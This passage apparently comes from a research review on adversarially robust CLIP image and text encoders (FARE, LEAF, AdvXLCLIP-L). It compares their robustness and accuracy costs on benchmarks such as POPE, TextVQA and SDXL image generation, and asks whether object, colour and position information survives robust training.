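On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, ordinary fine-tuning protected against the text attack as well as adversarial training did. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised accuracy under an image attack from 9 to 64 per cent, so ordinary training on an easy task can sometimes make a model more robust. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, only training on attacked captions helped much against altered text. Some of that gain may not be robustness in the strict sense, because a new class name can change the caption's meaning, and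 the encoder may have learned to accept the substitutes.

*Robustness in Both Domains* avoids most of this problem by changing only characters. Its method, LEAF, applies FARE's loss to text: it trains the encoder to give a misspelled caption nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the correctly spelled caption. To find a harmful misspelling quickly, LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and then tries 50 random characters there.

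The rule against creating new English words mattered for accuracy as well as fairness. Training without it taught the encoder to treat captions with different meanings as equivalent, and benign accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent, a much larger drop than with the rule.

The researchers then put the new encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL without retraining the generators. When one or more characters per prompt were attacked, SDXL's pictures matched the original captions better, by CLIP score, with the new encoders than with the standard ones. In a sample of five prompts with two changed characters, two of the pictures made with the standard encoders were completely unrelated to the originals. All five made with the new encoders resembled the originals, although one had the wrong number of objects.

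This shows that training the text encoder can make a generator more robust to misspellings, but the study did not test attacks on whole tokens, so the suffixes from GCG and MMP-Attack might still work. If a generator also uses T5, that encoder would need to be protected too.

### Objects, attributes and positions

None of these training studies reports robust accuracy separately for objects, attributes and spatial relations. Captioning scores and general question sets mix all three, and the CLIP score used for SDXL measures position poorly. Wang and colleagues included GQA, a set of questions about visual reasoning and composition, but did not test it under attack or split the results by question type. On GQA's unaltered pictures, LLaVA scored 62.0 per cent with CLIP, 56.1 with FARE and 61.8 with ΔCLIP.

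POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is present in an image, is the closest benchmark to a test of objects alone. Malik and colleagues ran it without an attack. They also report results on TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in photographs and therefore depend on fine detail.

| LLaVA-1.5, no attack | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence (POPE, F1 score) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 83.4 |
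| General questions (VQAv2) | 75.5% | 67.1% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| Reading text (TextVQA) | 42.9% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 39.0% |

FARE loses 28 per cent of CLIP's accuracy on reading text but only 11 per cent on general questions. AdvXLCLIP-L loses 9 per cent on reading text and 4 per cent on general questions. A likely reason, given in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), is that adversarial fine-tuning makes the vision encoder much less sensitive to small variations in pixels, some of which carry real detail.

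Fine detail explains only part of the loss in accuracy. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the stronger FARE encoder lost 14 points on car models and 21 on kinds of flower, which take close inspection to tell apart. But it also lost 17 points on CIFAR-10's ten broad classes, and only 6 on pet breeds, which take close inspection too.

Colours and positions need not suffer in the same way. A change of 4/255 cannot turn a red bus blue or move a bird across the picture, so an encoder could learn to ignore such changes and still record colour and position. Whether FARE does this for positions is uncertain, because its loss compares only summary vectors and so only indirectly protects the layout that Cui and colleagues found in the patch vectors.

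Keeping a model close to CLIP also preserves CLIP's weaknesses. If the original summary vector barely distinguishes left from right, a perfect copy will have the same problem. Ordinary training aimed at relations may not fix this either. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) found that three such attempts left CLIP's left-right score at chance.

On the text side, *Robustness in Both Domains* offers some indirect evidence. The researchers took the vectors of 100 captions and searched for text that would produce them. With the smallest CLIP model, the robust encoder raised the share of recovered words from 34 to 46 per cent. BLEU, a score that depends on word order, rose only from 8.3 to 12.2 out of 100, so the order of the words was still mostly lost.

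A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because several of these encoders are public. Researchers could ask LLaVA the same questions about objects, colours and left-right positions using CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L in turn as its image encoder, first on unaltered pictures and then under an attack optimized against each encoder.
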